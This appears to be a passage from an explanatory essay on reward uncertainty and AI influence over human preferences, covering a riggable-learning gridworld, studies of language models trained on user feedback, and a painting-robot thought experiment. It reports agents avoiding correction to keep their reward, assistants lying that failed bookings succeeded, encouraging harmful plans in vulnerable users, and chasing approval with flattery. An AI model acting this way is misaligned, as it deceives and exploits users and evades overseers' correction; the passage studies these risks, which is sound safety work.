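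Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a cost of 0.1 points per move. Until the ordinary agent asked a parent, its reward was an even mix of the two careers. A second agent used the counterfactual remedy described below. The researchers took the mother's answer as correct and ran each setup 1,000 times. These are the true scores of the policies the agents learned:

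| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always agree | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |

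The bottom row is the most troubling result for anyone who relies on reward uncertainty. The agent can predict that either parent would say "doctor", but its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. If it never asks, it stays as uncertain as it was at the start and keeps the even mix, under which the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points. That uncertainty gives it a reason to avoid being corrected. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because asking changes what the actions are worth.

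A riggable agent may even accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother reduced the reward by one point under both reward functions, an agent that knew she would say "banker" would still ask her, since it would earn 10 − 1 = 9 points as a banker and at most 1 as a doctor. The researchers prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to choose a policy that is certain to be worse under all of them.

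Their remedy is to have the AI pursue the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy. In their example, an AI told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope during the next hour can write its own. It gains nothing by tampering if it is told instead to maximise what someone would have written if nobody had switched it on. In the grid, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent pursued the career she would name and asked her only when it couldn't predict her answer.

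To use this remedy, the designer must decide many things in advance, including the default policy and what counts as "asking" or "a parent". Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

### What training on user feedback has produced

These results describe what an ideal planner would have reason to do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied whether ordinary training produces such strategies. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on approval and disapproval from other language models playing the users.

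Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users approved. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users approve of such encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

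Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety data, even up to 75% of the total, did little. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying to subtler attempts to discourage users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change.

These experiments are good evidence that training can lead an AI to find and exploit people's weaknesses, but weaker evidence that it leads an AI to change their preferences. Most conversations were a single exchange, in which the assistant could not gain later reward by changing the user. The closest test involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned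 to leave out the risks and made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to increase the harm, so the experiments provide little evidence about the long horizons in Carroll and colleagues' theorem.

Evidence from real users comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples to predict which chatbot replies users would give a heart emoji. They trained Llama 3 70B with a reward that combined these predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, they randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts. Giving the heart prediction a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% over the version that ignored it, and tripling that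 weight raised the rate by 28% over the same version.

The replies became more positive and bubbly. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the larger weight. With too much weight on hearts, the assistant began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which received hearts without improving the answers.

Random assignment shows that training caused the extra hearts, but not that anyone's preferences changed. Users may have liked cheerful replies all along. Hearts are also rare, at about one per 1,000 messages, so a 28% increase from that level would be roughly three more per 10,000. To test for a change in preferences, Han and colleagues could have moved all three groups to the same version afterwards and checked whether the groups still reacted differently.

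*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for the risk that a system gradually shifts what users want towards what suits its own objectives, and can then truthfully claim to be giving them what they want. The paper argues that this could happen but doesn't measure it. There is strong evidence that systems learn to win approval and, in simulation, that they exploit the people who give it too easily. The claim that they change real users' preferences to make them easier to satisfy still rests mainly on theory.

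### Uncertainty without a reason to steer people

An AI has no reason to steer people's preferences if it cannot affect them. A thermostat may have almost no influence on its owner's preferences, even if it is uncertain how warm she will want the house next winter. That is much less plausible for an assistant that talks to her every day.

The target for such an assistant has to be something it can't influence. Suppose the painting robot has to satisfy the tastes its owner would have had without its persuasion. Those tastes still switch as often as before, so the robot stays uncertain about them. If it doesn't persuade her, she can tell it what they are, and it earns 9.30 points a room as before. If it talks her into loving blue, she will say "blue" whatever she would otherwise have wanted, so it can no longer learn about those tastes from her answers. After about 40 days, its confidence falls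 below 60% and beige becomes its best choice, at 2 points a room. Persuasion gained the robot 0.70 points a room when it served her current tastes, but with the new target it eventually loses 7.30 points a room by persuading her.

The robot's training has to use this target too. A system that learns by trial and error from users' reactions can learn to persuade them, whatever its stated goal, because their reactions are its reward. The robot also needs a roughly correct model of its own influence. If it assumes it has none, it will treat answers it caused her to give as evidence of her preferences.

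Even when these conditions hold, they remove only the robot's incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. It may still change her by accident, or push her towards something she would have wanted without its influence, as Derek's AI did. It may also ignore a change of mind that she has good reason for. Suppose it truthfully tells her that blue paint will fade in her sunny rooms, and she asks for green. If it serves the tastes she would have had without the conversation, it will still paint the rooms blue. The designer could count changes caused by true information and exclude those caused by flattery, but would then have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

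The alternative is to let the robot serve her current tastes but forbid any policy that would make those tastes develop differently than if it did nothing. The robot would stay uncertain about her tastes because they change on their own, and it couldn't gain by changing them. But in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy this rule allows is doing nothing.

If a robot's owner can rewrite its goal whenever she likes, a robot that plans ahead may gain by influencing what she writes. Preventing her from changing the goal removes that incentive, but it also leaves her no way to correct a goal that the designer got wrong.
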